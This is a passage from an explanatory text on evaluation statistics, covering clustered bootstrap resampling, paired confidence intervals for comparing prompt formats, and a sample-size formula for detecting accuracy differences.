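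Takahashi and colleagues omit this correction from their own example. They calculate an interval of 0.801 to 0.809 for the macro-F1 of a program that recognizes sleep stages, using a formula that treats about 59,000 half-minute recordings from 62 people as independent. An interval for how well the program works on new people should come from resampling the 62 people and would probably be much wider.

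Other studies have data that are grouped in similar ways. Lugoloobi and colleagues had all 14 browsing models carry out the same tasks, so a resample should draw tasks and keep each task's 14 sessions together. The memories in the benchmark by Aperstein and colleagues come from 1,994 interview transcripts. Resampling transcripts accounts for overlap between memories from the same transcript, but memories from different transcripts can also concern the same person or place. Sinhal and colleagues say they should have resampled patients instead of image patches but couldn't, because the public data don't identify the patients.

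### Procedures in published studies

Studies that report intervals use quite different procedures, and the number of resamples is the least important difference. With 500 resamples, about 12 scores lie beyond each end of the interval. With 10,000 there are 250, which only makes the ends more stable. The choice of what to draw matters more:

| Material | What each resample draws | Resamples | Interval for |
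|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | Patches | 10,000 | Paired difference |
| Political texts | Documents | 2,000 | Paired difference |
| Political texts with reassigned definitions | Rearrangements, then documents | 5,000 | Paired difference |
| Retinal images | Images | Not given | Paired difference |
| Protein images | Genes | 1,000 | Single score |
| Tumor reports | Reports | 3,000 | Single score |
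| Research abstracts | Predictions | 1,000 | Single score |
| Antibody data | Nothing (five runs) | – | Mean of the runs |

The tumor reports are from *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models*, which uses percentile intervals for accuracy and F1. The abstracts are from *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, which uses Takahashi and colleagues' formula for F1 and the bootstrap for its other metrics. It also reports the average of the resampled scores instead of the observed score. This makes almost no difference for accuracy but can slightly bias a metric like precision.

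A comparison of formats needs a paired interval like those in the first four rows. Counting unusable replies as errors keeps every comparison on the same items. Sinhal and colleagues left such replies out, so their three comparisons on the same 1,800 patches covered 1,533, 1,448 and 1,647 of them, and the differences don't add up exactly.

### Intervals that include zero

Two formats may differ in accuracy even when the interval for their difference includes zero. When neither tissue prompt banned reasoning, asking for three classes instead of nine changed accuracy by −0.1 points on the main set, with an interval of −3.0 to +2.8. Asking for three classes could therefore lower or raise accuracy by up to about 3 points.

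Before running a test, a researcher can estimate the smallest difference it would probably detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, this is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. The shop's test has a standard error of 0.034, so it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.09. Solving for the number of messages gives a version of Miller's sample-size formula:

n = 2.8² × (variance of the per-message difference) / (difference to detect)²

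Detecting a difference of 0.03 takes about 2,200 messages if the formats disagree on a quarter of them, as in the shop's test, and about 870 if they disagree on a tenth. A small pilot test can estimate how often the formats disagree.
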